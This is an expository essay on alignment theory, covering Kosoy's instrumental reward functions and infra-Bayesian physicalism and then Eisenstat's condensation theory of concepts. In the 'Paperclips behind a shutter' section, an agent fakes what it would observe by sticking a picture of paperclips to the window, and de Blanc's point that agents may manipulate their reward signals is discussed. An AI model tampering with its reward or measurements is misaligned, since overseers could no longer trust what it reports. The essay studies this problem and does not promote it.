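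Suppose a box has two buttons and a lamp that either lights or stays dark after each press. Over one step, the box's instrumental state is the pair (p, q), where p is the probability that the lamp lights if we press the first button and q is the probability that it lights if we press the second. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, so the states form a square. In the unlearnable example, where only one observation is possible, all three states of the world correspond to the same instrumental state.

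The centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2), is an even mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0), and also of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone who gets a single press cannot distinguish a box whose lamp lights at random from one that a coin flip has set to "always light" or "always dark", so over one step the two count as the same state.

### Which rewards are possible

An instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function from instrumental states to numbers. A function is affine if its value at any mixture of two states is the same mixture of its values at those states. On the square, the affine functions are those of the form a + bp + cq.

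The function (p + q)/2 is therefore a possible reward, but the product pq is not. Both equal 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so an even lottery between these two states has an expected reward of 1/2 under either function. The lottery is the same instrumental state as the centre, where (p + q)/2 is also 1/2 but pq is 1/4. If we value lotteries by their expected reward, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require, pq gives this state two different values, depending on how we describe it.

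An agent can still care about combinations of responses. Over two steps, it can press the first button and then the second, and its reward can be the probability that the lamp lights both times. That probability is 1/2 for the box that a coin flip has set to "always light" or "always dark", and 1/4 for the box whose lamp lights at random each time. Over two steps these boxes are different states, because an experiment can distinguish them.

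The other condition, continuity, concerns the distant future. Two instrumental states are close if they respond almost identically for a long time, even if they behave differently afterwards. A continuous reward gives nearly equal values to states that are close enough. This excludes some natural goals. Suppose the box has only one button, and the reward is 1 if the lamp ever lights and 0 if it never does. Boxes whose lamps first light at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are all worth 1, but they get closer and closer to a box whose lamp never lights, which is worth 0. The reward becomes continuous if it shrinks with delay, for instance if it is 1/2 for a lamp that first lights at step 1, 1/4 at step 2 and 1/8 at step 3.

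### An experiment for every reward

Kosoy's second definition starts from experiments. An experiment is a policy that can choose to stop, and eventually does with probability 1 in every environment. A fixed rule r then scores the record h of everything the agent did and saw. The reward of a state μ is the expected score of an experiment that begins in that state, R(μ) = E[r(h)].

She proves in Theorem 1 that the two definitions are equivalent. Every experiment with bounded scores gives a continuous affine reward. Conversely, for every continuous affine reward with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose expected score equals the reward in every state. The score from a single run may be far from the reward, but it is an unbiased estimate, so the scores are right on average.

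The first half is easier. An experiment on a mixture of two states produces the same mixture of records, so the expected score is affine. To prove that it is continuous, Kosoy shows that the experiment very probably stops within some fixed number of steps, whatever the environment. Otherwise, some series of environments in which it ran longer and longer would approach an environment in which it might never stop, which the definition rules out. Two environments that respond almost identically for that number of steps therefore give almost the same expected score.

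To prove the converse, Kosoy constructs an experiment for any given reward. Suppose the reward is 0.2p + 0.6q on the square. The agent cannot press both buttons in the same initial state, so it picks one at random, the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, and scores 0.8 if the lamp lights. Its expected score is 1/4 × 0.8p + 3/4 × 0.8q = 0.2p + 0.6q, which is the reward. Repeating this after each observation gives an experiment for any reward that depends on a finite number of steps.

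Even when a continuous reward depends on the endless future, Kosoy can approximate it as closely as she likes with rewards that depend on finitely many steps. She writes the reward as a first approximation plus an infinite series of corrections, chosen so that their sizes add up to less than 1. The experiment picks one of these terms at random, with larger corrections more likely, and measures only that term, so each run is finite. The scores are somewhat larger than the reward to make up for the terms that the run leaves out.

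This is good evidence for the definition, because "continuous and affine" is stated without reference to experiments. But an experiment that always ends can still take a very long time on average. Kosoy proves that the average time stays below a fixed limit if the reward's dependence on later steps decreases quickly enough.

### Paperclips behind a shutter

Kosoy illustrates the idea with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants to make paperclips. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside. The box contains scrap metal, manipulators that the levers control, and a few mice that run around and disrupt things. The levers make sounds that hint at what is happening inside, and the box has a window with a shutter. If Clippy opens the shutter, it glimpses the metal, but the manipulators then move chaotically and ruin whatever it has made.

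A reward for seeing paperclips would give Clippy a reason to keep opening the shutter. An instrumental reward can instead be highest in states where opening the shutter would reveal paperclips. Clippy then does best by keeping the shutter closed most of the time and opening it occasionally to learn which lever movements work.

However, Clippy could earn this reward by sticking a picture of paperclips to the inside of the glass. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) objected that ordinary reward signals are only a proxy for changes in the outside world, and that an agent may try to manipulate them. Kosoy's definition rewards the agent for what it would see if it looked, so it has no incentive to look, but it can still gain by faking what it would see. A more thorough experiment, such as weighing what is in the box, might expose the picture. Theorem 1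 allows any such experiment, but someone has to think of one that would detect the fake.

### Rewards for past behaviour

A reward could also depend on what the agent has already done and seen. Kosoy calls a reward of this kind semi-instrumental. An agent can still estimate it by experiment, but only if it remembers its whole history.

Every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward, so we learn little about an agent's goals, and nothing about whether it is intelligent, from the fact that it maximises one. For example, always pressing the first button is optimal, whatever the agent believes about the world, if the reward is 1 as long as every past action was a press of the first button and 0 otherwise. The same construction works for a policy of pressing buttons in alphabetical order of their labels, or for one that results from a fault in the wiring.

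An instrumental reward depends only on how the world would respond from now on, so it cannot reward past obedience to a rule unless the world still contains a record of that obedience. Kosoy cautiously suggests that this makes instrumental rewards a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

The same problem arises when we try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued from cases like these that one cannot infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, and *The learning-theoretic agenda* includes a conjecture about when a policy determines a utility function. A commenter asked whether the policy would stay optimal if one changed the function slightly, far from anything the policy does. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture "obviously false" as stated, since one can set the utility to zero after an action that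 the policy never takes. Kosoy then suggested some ways to repair it.

### The cost of measuring

Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable experiment exists, but an agent that spends all its time on experiments achieves nothing else. Kosoy's Theorem 2 limits the regret of an agent that has to experiment and also get other things done. The case it covers is simpler than the paperclip box because the agent always sees what state the world is in, though it does not know what that state is worth. In her example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it does not know whether gold is heavier than silver until it tests a ball.

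The agent in the theorem picks a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by how probable it considers each one, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Then it performs the experiment that estimates the reward, updates its beliefs and picks again.

Let γ be the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the unlearnable example. Kosoy multiplies total reward by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, so that the agent cares about a longer and longer future, its regret is in the limit at most a constant times

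∛[(τ + t_est) (D_MB + 1) (D_RVO + 1) (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

The constant is the same for every problem. The other quantities are:

- t_est, the average length of the experiment in the worst case;
- τ, the most total reward that an agent with the best policy could lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one;
- D_MB, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable reward functions grows as we compare them more finely;
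- D_RVO, which is roughly the number of states whose rewards the agent may have to measure before it can predict the rest.

The bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so a patient enough agent does almost as well as an informed one. In the unlearnable example, the averaged regret is γ/2, which rises towards 1/2.

The corresponding bound for perceived rewards has a square root instead of a cube root, so it shrinks faster. Ignoring the logarithm, if 1 − γ falls by a factor of 1,000, the square root falls by a factor of about 32 and the cube root by a factor of 10.

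The cube root comes from a trade-off in how often the agent experiments. If it acts for about T steps between experiments, the experiments reduce its average reward by roughly (τ + t_est)/T. A larger T shrinks this loss but slows learning, which reduces average reward by roughly √(bT), where b stands for all the terms in the bound except τ + t_est. Balancing the two losses makes each the cube root of (τ + t_est) × b. For example, if τ + t_est is 10 and b is one ten-millionth, the best T is about 1,000, and each loss is about 0.01. With T = 100, the loss from experiments alone would be 0.1. An agent that perceives its reward does not face this trade-off, because it learns about the reward while it works.

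According to Kosoy, Krueger and colleagues studied a special case in 2016 in which an agent can accept a fixed penalty to learn its reward immediately. They reported experiments but did not prove a bound on regret.

The regret also includes a square-root term that depends on how varied the possible laws of the environment are. This term becomes negligible as γ approaches 1, but Kosoy warns that it could be large in practice because realistic models can have exponentially many states. She left environments with hidden states for later work, so the bound does not apply to Clippy, who cannot see the metal while the shutter is closed. The bound also requires τ to be finite, which excludes environments where irreversible disasters can happen.

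### Goals that outlive the agent

Death is the most obvious irreversible event, and people often care about what happens after they die. They write wills, and some die to save others. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can stop an assassin's bullets only with its own body. If its goal is to keep a person alive, blocking the bullets can be right even though it destroys the robot.

Instrumental rewards have trouble making the robot sacrifice itself only when this would save the person. The theory assumes an endless series of observations, so the simplest way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before. But then all deaths lead to the same instrumental state, which can have only one reward. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is 1 while it and the person are both alive, and 0 if it survives and the person does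 not. If the reward for being dead is above 0, the robot will block the bullets, but it will also destroy itself when the person is already dead. If the reward for being dead is 0 or less, the robot has no reason to sacrifice itself to save the person.

Kosoy considers several solutions. The agent might expect to become a "ghost" that still observes the world but can no longer affect it. For example, an AI connected to a camera might find it simplest to assume that the video continues after its shutdown. Different deaths would then lead to different instrumental states, but Kosoy thinks this idea is too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. We could also stop requiring that the agent be able to learn, and ask only that it choose the best policy given its initial beliefs. That would allow any number of dead states with different rewards, but guarantee nothing about how well the agent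 does in any particular environment.

Kosoy seems to prefer a third approach, in which the agent can consult an adviser who knows which actions are irreversible. Rewards in dead states could then be arbitrary, because the agent would learn about them from the adviser. Rewards in living states would still have to be instrumental, and the agent would need a safe way to measure them. Kosoy thinks one could plausibly prove a reasonable regret bound under these assumptions, but she did not do so in the 2019 post. If the adviser acted to shut the agent down, the agent would help. Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others are following such advice from the rest of society. This would explain self-sacrifice by individuals but not by humanity as a whole, which would have nobody to advise it.

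### Values that no experiment can reach

Instrumental rewards also exclude some values that have nothing to do with the agent's death. Someone may hope that the members of a civilisation that died out long ago without a trace were happy, but no experiment could now reveal whether they were. A happy past and a miserable one lead to the same instrumental state today, so an instrumental reward must be the same for both.

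Kosoy's unlearnable example is a good argument that an agent can't learn about such rewards, but a weaker argument that it shouldn't care about them. The agent in that example still has an expected reward of 5, and it would have a reason to prefer one button if it had some reason to consider one hypothesis more likely. People often act on beliefs they can't test. Kosoy also allows unobservable rewards in the version of the theory that drops learning. Her definition therefore covers the goals an agent can get better at pursuing through experience, which is a narrower set than the goals it could care about.

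### When the model of the world changes

An agent's goal can also become unclear when the agent finds a better model of the world. De Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its account of what exists, has changed while its goal is still defined in terms of the old one.

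De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite list of hidden states, with rules for how actions change the state and what the agent sees. The translation φ matches each new state with a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's value is the expected value of the old states under that distribution. To find φ, de Blanc adds a second translation in the opposite direction and searches for the pair with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions.

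In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same translation would make the new fourth cell worth 1 and the new middle cell worth about 1/2. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too long for large models.

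An instrumental reward needs no translation, because every model specifies how its states respond to actions. In the corridor, one possible experiment is to step left, then step right, and score 1 if the right end is in view. Only the right end passes this test, whether the corridor has four cells or five. Another experiment is to keep stepping left, and score 1 if the left end first comes into view on the third step. In the four-cell corridor, only the right end passes this test, but in the five-cell corridor, only the fourth cell does. De Blanc had mentioned the fourth cell as an answer one could defend by "stretching plausibility a bit".

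A goal stated in only one model can therefore correspond to many instrumental rewards that agree about that model's states but disagree about others. Kosoy suggests choosing the reward that varies least across the other states, but there is usually more than one such reward. She also suggests choosing the one with the shortest description, meaning the shortest program that specifies an experiment and its scores. She does not know whether de Blanc's translation produces an instrumental reward, and sees no reason why it should.

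### Value as a property of computations

Kosoy later tried a different approach with Alexander Appel. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) assigns value to the computations that the physical universe runs. A selfish agent values certain runs of its own program. An agent that wants diamonds starts from some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. It values a history containing diamonds if the universe runs the computation that simulates that history.

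This approach requires finding out which computations a given universe runs, instead of translating goals between models. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and we do not know which. If it outputs 1, a lamp is on with probability 0.9, and if it outputs 0, the lamp is on with probability 0.2. This dependence of the lamp on the output is evidence that something in the universe is running the program. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 (lamp on) + 0.1 (lamp off) = 0.3, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the output. Kosoy and Appel's theory therefore gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the universe is not running the program. They call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

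The calculation works only if the agent does not express its uncertainty about the program's output as a single probability. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent the agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions and judge each policy by its worst case in that set, an approach called infra-Bayesianism.

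The theory can handle two of the cases that are a problem for instrumental rewards. The bodyguard robot can value the computations that make up the person's life, which can continue after the robot's own program has stopped. The agent that wants diamonds can switch from classical to quantum physics and then check whether the quantum world carries out the classical computation. But someone still has to choose the theory that defines "diamond". Kosoy and Appel accept that different definitions might agree in our universe and differ in others, and they don't think any single choice is the right one. Their approach also seems to imply that an exact computer simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond, which many people would reject. They had not yet worked out how to define such goals when the theory of physics involves chance.

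The theory also has a surprising consequence that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better. A selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room may prefer either colour, but it must rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both as the best. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent. More generally, no outcome is worse for an agent than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world can never make things worse.

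The principle follows from the way the theory detects computations. Evidence can show that the universe is running a program but never that it is not, because a closer look might always reveal the program in some small detail. An agent that wants to prevent a certain computation, such as one that amounts to someone's suffering, can therefore never rule out that it is running anyway. Since the agent judges by the worst case, a world where nobody has started the computation seems as bad to it as one where somebody has, so it has no reason to stop anyone from starting the computation.

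This is a serious problem, because people clearly do consider some possible worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel list four responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- perfect physicalists have to obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists;
- something is wrong with the theory;
- an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so it may rank death above the worst outcome because it gives some probability to an afterlife;
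- we should accept the principle, however odd it seems.

They also argue that an AI that adopted a person's goals in this form would usually do almost as well as possible, because it would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something worse. One exception is an AI that serves several people by making a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob, and the AI would not count them as bad.

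About a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of required accepting something strange. She later added a note that there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, about a version of the theory without the principle.

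Kosoy and Appel gave no regret bound for the 2021 theory, so they did not show how well a physicalist agent could learn to achieve its goals. In 2023, *The learning-theoretic agenda* still listed "value ontology", the problem of defining goals over things an agent does not observe, as one of five key problems. It also described Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed method in which an AI would use infra-Bayesian physicalism to learn a person's values and act on them.

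Much of Kosoy's more recent work is about learning in general. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory includes her paper on "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her funding proposal for the small research group she runs with Appel, lists three main topics: learning that exploits the way complex patterns are built from simpler ones, interactions between several agents, and agents that reason about their own thinking. She hopes work on the last topic will explain how an agent can cope with dangerous irreversible events, which her 2019 regret bound excludes by assumption.

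## Concepts as a way of storing answers

Accuracy alone cannot make one set of concepts better than another. Someone who grew up with Goodman's words "grue" and "bleen" could describe emeralds as accurately as anyone who says "green" and "blue". An agent that wants diamonds could choose between definitions of "diamond" that agree about every stone in our universe.

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* scores a set of concepts by how much stored information we have to fetch to answer the questions we might face, with less being better. The paper's main theorem, about when two reasoners will arrive at similar concepts, relies on this score.

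### Why the shortest record is not the best

Brevity is the more familiar standard. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025), a review of Eisenstat's paper, gives the example of Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. Most are starlings, so she saves ink by naming the species only when a bird is not a starling. Modern codes come very close to the limit entropy sets on this kind of saving.

But a short record can be slow to consult. Suppose a goldfinch visits on one day in ten, at random. A diary with a yes or no for each day takes 1,000 bits for 1,000 days. The best possible code needs only about 470, and Alice can get close to that by recording only the gaps between visits. To find out whether a goldfinch came on day 700, however, she has to add up the gaps from the beginning, which means reading about 330 bits instead of the single bit she would read in the yes-or-no diary.

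Demski makes the same complaint about algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The mathematics allows that program to be an unintelligible mess, though people tend to imagine something like an elegant scientific theory. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) makes this point more generally. Information theory can specify which information a representation keeps, but it is "largely agnostic" about how the representation is organised inside.

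### The information desk

Demski explains condensation with the example of an information desk. Each guest asks one or more questions from a known list, all at once. The clerks remember nothing, so they rely on notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of the guest's questions. The goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up or how much thinking the clerk has to do.

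Suppose guests ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. The equations take 30 pages, the rest of fluid mechanics takes 50, and the rest of population dynamics takes 40. If each subject's notebook has its own copy of the equations, answering a guest who asks about both subjects requires 80 + 70 = 150 pages. If the equations have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects, it requires only 30 + 50 + 40 = 120 pages, and answering a guest who asks about one subject requires no more pages than before.

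Storing the shared equations separately saves pages only because some guests ask about both subjects. If everyone asked one question at a time, duplicating the equations would not increase the number of pages retrieved, and the clerks would have no reason to separate out what the subjects share. At the opposite extreme, with one big notebook that has every tag, the clerks would have to retrieve 120 pages for every guest. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the property the desk needs "local relevance", which means we can answer typical questions by retrieving small parts of the information.

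### Givens, latents and scores

Eisenstat's paper replaces the notebooks with random variables. The variables we may have to report are the givens, X₁ to Xₙ. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoided calling them "observables" because dividing our observations into variables already imposes a set of concepts on them. Givens can also be things we never observe directly but already believe in.

The notebooks become latent variables, and the tags become a contribution relation, which specifies the givens that each latent helps to determine. Two latents that contribute to the same set of givens can be combined, so we need only one latent Y_J for each non-empty set J of givens, and many of these will be blank. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it exactly. The latents do not have to be functions of the givens, so a new concept may not be definable from the old ones.

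When someone asks for a set Q of givens, we fetch every Y_J whose set J has at least one member in Q. Eisenstat defines two measures of the cost, where H stands for entropy:

- The simple score of Q is the sum of H(Y_J) over the latents we fetch.
- The conditioned score of Q is the sum, over the same latents, of the entropy of Y_J given all the latents that contribute to everything in J and to something else as well.

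The conditioned score is lower because the tags make a clerk always fetch the notebook on differential equations along with the one on fluid mechanics. The fluid mechanics notebook can therefore use the equations without explaining them.

Neither score can be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the givens in Q. To see why, we list the latents we fetch from most tags to fewest. The conditioned score counts the entropy of each latent given only some of the latents before it. This is at least its entropy given all of them, because extra information never increases entropy on average. The entropies given all earlier latents add up to the joint entropy of the fetched latents, which is at least H(X_Q) because those latents determine X_Q.

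A perfect condensation is a set of latents whose conditioned score equals this bound for every set of questions. It gives every guest the lowest possible conditioned score, so we can recognise it without knowing how often guests ask each question. Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation simply-perfect if even its simple score equals the bound.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026), a post from a research fellowship, splits any excess over the bound into two parts. The first is repetition, measured by the dependence between latents that their shared superiors (the latents with more tags) do not account for. The second is irrelevant reading, measured by the uncertainty that remains about the latents we fetched once we know the answers. Both have to be zero for a perfect condensation.

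### Three bits and two questions

Let U, V₁ and V₂ be independent fair bits, and let the two givens be A = (U, V₁) and B = (U, V₂). Each given has an entropy of 2 bits, and their joint entropy is 3 bits because both contain U. The table compares three ways of storing the answers.

| Notebooks | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (tags A and B), V₁ (tag A), V₂ (tag B) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
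| A (tag A), B (tag B) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| U, V₁ and V₂ together (tags A and B) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower bound | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Separate notebooks for the three bits meet the bound every time, so they form a perfect condensation, and also a simply-perfect one. If there is instead one notebook per question, a guest who asks for both answers reads U twice. A single notebook avoids this repetition, but a guest who asks only for A must also read V₂, which has nothing to do with A. The single notebook is still ideal as a compressed record, since it stores all the data in 3 bits.

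The two scores differ if we keep U in its shared notebook but write all of A, instead of only V₁, in the notebook for A. The simple score of A rises to 1 + 2 = 3, but the conditioned score is still 2, because anyone who has U needs only one more bit to find A. This arrangement can be perfect without being simply-perfect.

One book per question is not always "perfect" by Eisenstat's definitions, as the second row of the table shows, although a commenter on Demski's review claimed it is. Books with a single tag have no superiors to condition on, so both scores are the sum of the separate entropies, which equals the joint entropy only if the givens are independent. The commenter would be right if clerks could choose which books to fetch. We could then write one book for A, one for B and one for guests who want both, and every guest would get exactly what they needed.

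One can also identify the right concept and still give it the wrong tags. In an example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a coin chooses between two topics, animals and tools, and three words are then drawn independently from the two available for that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The topic is 1 bit, and each word adds 1 more. The best arrangement gives the topic its own notebook with all three tags.

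If the topic's notebook lacks the tag for the first word, the first word's notebook must also include the topic. A guest who asks for the first two words then needs 4 bits instead of 3, and one who asks for all three needs 5 instead of 4. The number doesn't change for guests who ask for only the last two words. This is why a concept in Eisenstat's theory includes its tags as well as its content.

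### Three bits with no perfect arrangement

Some sets of givens have no perfect condensation. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let C be their exclusive-or, the same pattern that causes trouble for factored sets. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and any two together have 2 bits. All three together also have 2 bits, because any two determine the third.

In a perfect condensation, the answer to any one question determines the contents of every notebook we fetch for it. So a notebook tagged for both A and B must be a function of A alone and also of B alone. Since A and B are independent, that notebook must be blank. The same is true of every other pair, so all the shared notebooks are blank and each bit must be stored in full in its own notebook. A guest who asks for all three then has to fetch 3 bits, although the bound is 2.

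We can also see the problem by working out how much each notebook would have to contain. With only two givens, the shared notebook in a perfect condensation must hold H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), which is their mutual information. In the example with U this is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, exactly the size of U. With three givens, the notebook that has all three tags must hold

H(A) + H(B) + H(C) − H(A,B) − H(A,C) − H(B,C) + H(A,B,C).

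This quantity, called interaction information, is the mutual information of A and B minus their mutual information given C. For the exclusive-or it is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, so the totals would match only if one notebook contained minus one bit. The value is negative because A and B share no information at first, but given C, either one reveals the other.

Because no notebook can do that, any arrangement must make guests read at least one unnecessary bit in total across four possible requests: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three. We can choose which request includes the extra bit. With one notebook for each given, only the guest who wants all three reads an extra bit. If we instead store just A and B and add a tag for C to both notebooks, that guest reads only 2 bits, but the guest who wants only C also reads 2 bits instead of 1. Neither arrangement is better for every guest, so the choice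 depends on how often guests make each request.

This limits the theory, because the frequency of requests does not matter when a perfect condensation exists. Like the exclusive-or, a sum, a parity check or a comparison can make independent quantities dependent once we know the result. People often ask about such results, so the problem is not confined to artificial examples.

### A coin of unknown bias

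Demski gives negative interaction information as the basic reason why perfect condensation can be impossible, but his own example of a coin with an unknown bias shows that it is not the only one. In the example, the givens are the results of many flips of the coin. The coin's bias is the top latent, Demski's term for the latent that contributes to all the givens. Each bottom latent contributes to only one given and records what is left over in that flip. The bias belongs in the top latent only if it is unknown. If everyone knew it, its entropy would be zero, and it would just be background knowledge.

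Suppose someone draws a coin at random from the bag that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, then flips it repeatedly. The top latent is the identity of the coin, which takes 1 bit. Given the coin, a flip has 1 bit of entropy if the coin is fair and none if it has two heads, so the average is half a bit. The conditioned score for n flips is therefore 1 + n/2. A single flip lands heads with probability 3/4, so without a top latent, each flip takes about 0.81 bits.

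| Flips requested | No top latent | Coin as top latent | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 8.11 | 6.00 | 5.99 |

The concept of "which coin it is" takes more bits to store than it saves for guests who ask about one, two or three flips, but it saves bits overall for guests who ask about four or more. The excess over the bound is the uncertainty about the coin that remains after seeing the flips the guest asked about. This is about 0.69 bits after one flip but only 0.006 after ten, because a single tail proves that the coin is fair, and ten heads in a row are strong evidence that it is not.

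No other latents would be perfect either. A notebook shared by two flips would have to be readable from each flip alone. But all four combinations of two flips are possible, so knowing one result never rules out either result for the other, and the shared notebook would have to be blank. Yet the flips are not independent, and their mutual information is about 0.07 bits. A notebook could hold this amount, unlike the minus one bit that the exclusive-or requires, but no variable readable from each flip alone contains it.

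This matters because most scientific concepts are more like the bias than the shared bit U. We estimate a climate from many days of weather, and no single day reveals it. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat works with a looser condition called almost perfect condensation, which requires only that we can approximately recover a latent from enough of the givens it contributes to. In his example, someone draws dice with different biases from a bag and rolls each many times. Each given is the sum of two rolls from different dice. We can learn little about either die from one sum, but we can infer the biases from enough of them. Eisenstat calls the example somewhat artificial and would like better ones.

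In the same post, Eisenstat points out that the looser condition has no clear relation to compression, and hopes that someone can connect it to the scores. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* partly makes this connection. If the conditioned scores are all close to the bound, then latents are nearly recoverable from the givens, and the dependence between them almost entirely follows the hierarchy of tags, as almost perfect condensation requires. The reverse needs a stronger assumption about recovery because, in the bag of coins example, many flips identify the coin almost exactly while the score for a single flip remains far above the bound.

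The scores also slightly understate how many bits real notebooks need. Recording a single flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten takes a whole bit, although the flip's entropy is less than half a bit. If we record flips in pairs, writing 0 for two heads, 10 for a head and then a tail, 110 for a tail and then a head, and 111 for two tails, a pair takes 1.29 bits on average instead of 2. But a guest who wants only one of the two flips must now fetch 1.29 bits on average instead of 1. Compression can approach its theoretical limit by combining ever larger batches of data, but Demski notes that condensation often cannot, because larger batches increase the number of bits a guest must fetch for a single answer.

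### Scoring the concepts in a language model

Eisenstat's paper gives no procedure for finding good latents. Searching through all the possibilities quickly becomes impractical, because each additional given doubles the number of possible sets of tags. Three givens allow seven sets, and fifty allow about a million billion. Kirchner therefore used the score to compare concepts that other methods had found.

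The givens were the words at each position in a short text. Kirchner extracted candidate concepts from the internal activity of small language models using a sparse autoencoder, which finds features of which only a few are active at a time, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the positions whose words it correlated with. The words stayed in their own notebooks, so Kirchner measured success by how many bits a method saved compared with storing only the words.

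In artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the saving that the true concepts would give. It scored best when each feature was active 15% of the time, the true frequency of the concepts. The sparse autoencoder also did best on the openings of children's stories, though by a smaller margin. One of its features detected the phrase "once upon a time there was a".

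Principal component analysis outperformed the sparse autoencoder on a task where five random words were followed by a repeat of the first. The first and last positions contain the same word, drawn from 50 possibilities, so they share about 5.6 bits of information. The sparse autoencoder used its four features to detect four individual words, each present 2% of the time, which together provide only about 0.6 bits. Principal component analysis divided the 50 words into large groups, so its four features carried more information.

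These results are modest evidence that high-scoring concepts tend to be meaningful. The score recovered most of a known answer, and it did not simply favour one method. But in the last task, four vague groupings of words scored better than four precise ones that a person would find easier to interpret. Kirchner warns that the exact savings depend on choices in the procedure, and trusts the ranking of the methods more than the numbers.

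### Who chooses the questions

Demski finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. A guest who wants the capitals of France and Germany could be asking one complicated question instead of two, and an intelligent clerk could use an index to fetch only what is needed. But if clerks can fetch any notebook, the problem becomes trivial, because the best library has a separate notebook for every possible request. For A and B, that takes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits of shelf space, whereas U, V₁ and V₂ take only 3.

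Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. The best option is to compress everything together if only storage matters, and to write out every answer separately if only retrieval matters. Useful abstractions might then appear between these extremes, without a special rule about tags. Nobody has worked out such a theory, and it would also need to account for the time spent thinking. The clerks at Demski's desk can follow any instructions instantly, so a notebook that takes a century to decipher counts as no worse than a clear one of the same length.

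The theory also takes the questions as given. Suppose the questions about the same three bits were instead "What is U?" and "What are V₁ and V₂?". Two notebooks would then be perfect, and nothing would separate V₁ from V₂, because nobody asks for one without the other. This seems right for a theory of useful concepts, since people who never need a distinction often have no words for it. But condensation therefore depends on the questions it is given, much as Pearl's method depends on its list of variables.

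Kirchner ran into this problem with random passages from the web, where no method saved a meaningful number of bits. Web pages may still contain shared concepts, because Kirchner had asked about the word at each position, and in a passage that starts at a random point, the fourth word has no particular role. Kirchner suggests that questions about grammatical units, such as noun phrases and clauses, might work better.

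## When two reasoners arrive at the same concepts

Two people who ask the same questions might answer them with different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out a similar problem in science, where two models can make the same predictions but have quite different internal structures. If nothing favours one structure over another, concepts seem to be invented rather than found.

In practice, people's concepts agree well. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain many concepts that people recognise, and that different networks develop similar ones. Their theory of natural latents and Eisenstat's theory of condensation are both attempts to find conditions that guarantee such agreement.

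### Eisenstat's comparison theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a condensation of the same givens. For any set J of givens, let Alice's concept for J be all her latents that contribute to every given in J, including any that also contribute to other givens, and define Bob's the same way. In the notebook analogy, these are the notebooks with a tag for every question in J. Eisenstat proves that if both condensations are perfect, then for every J, Alice's and Bob's concepts are functions of each other, so they carry the same information.

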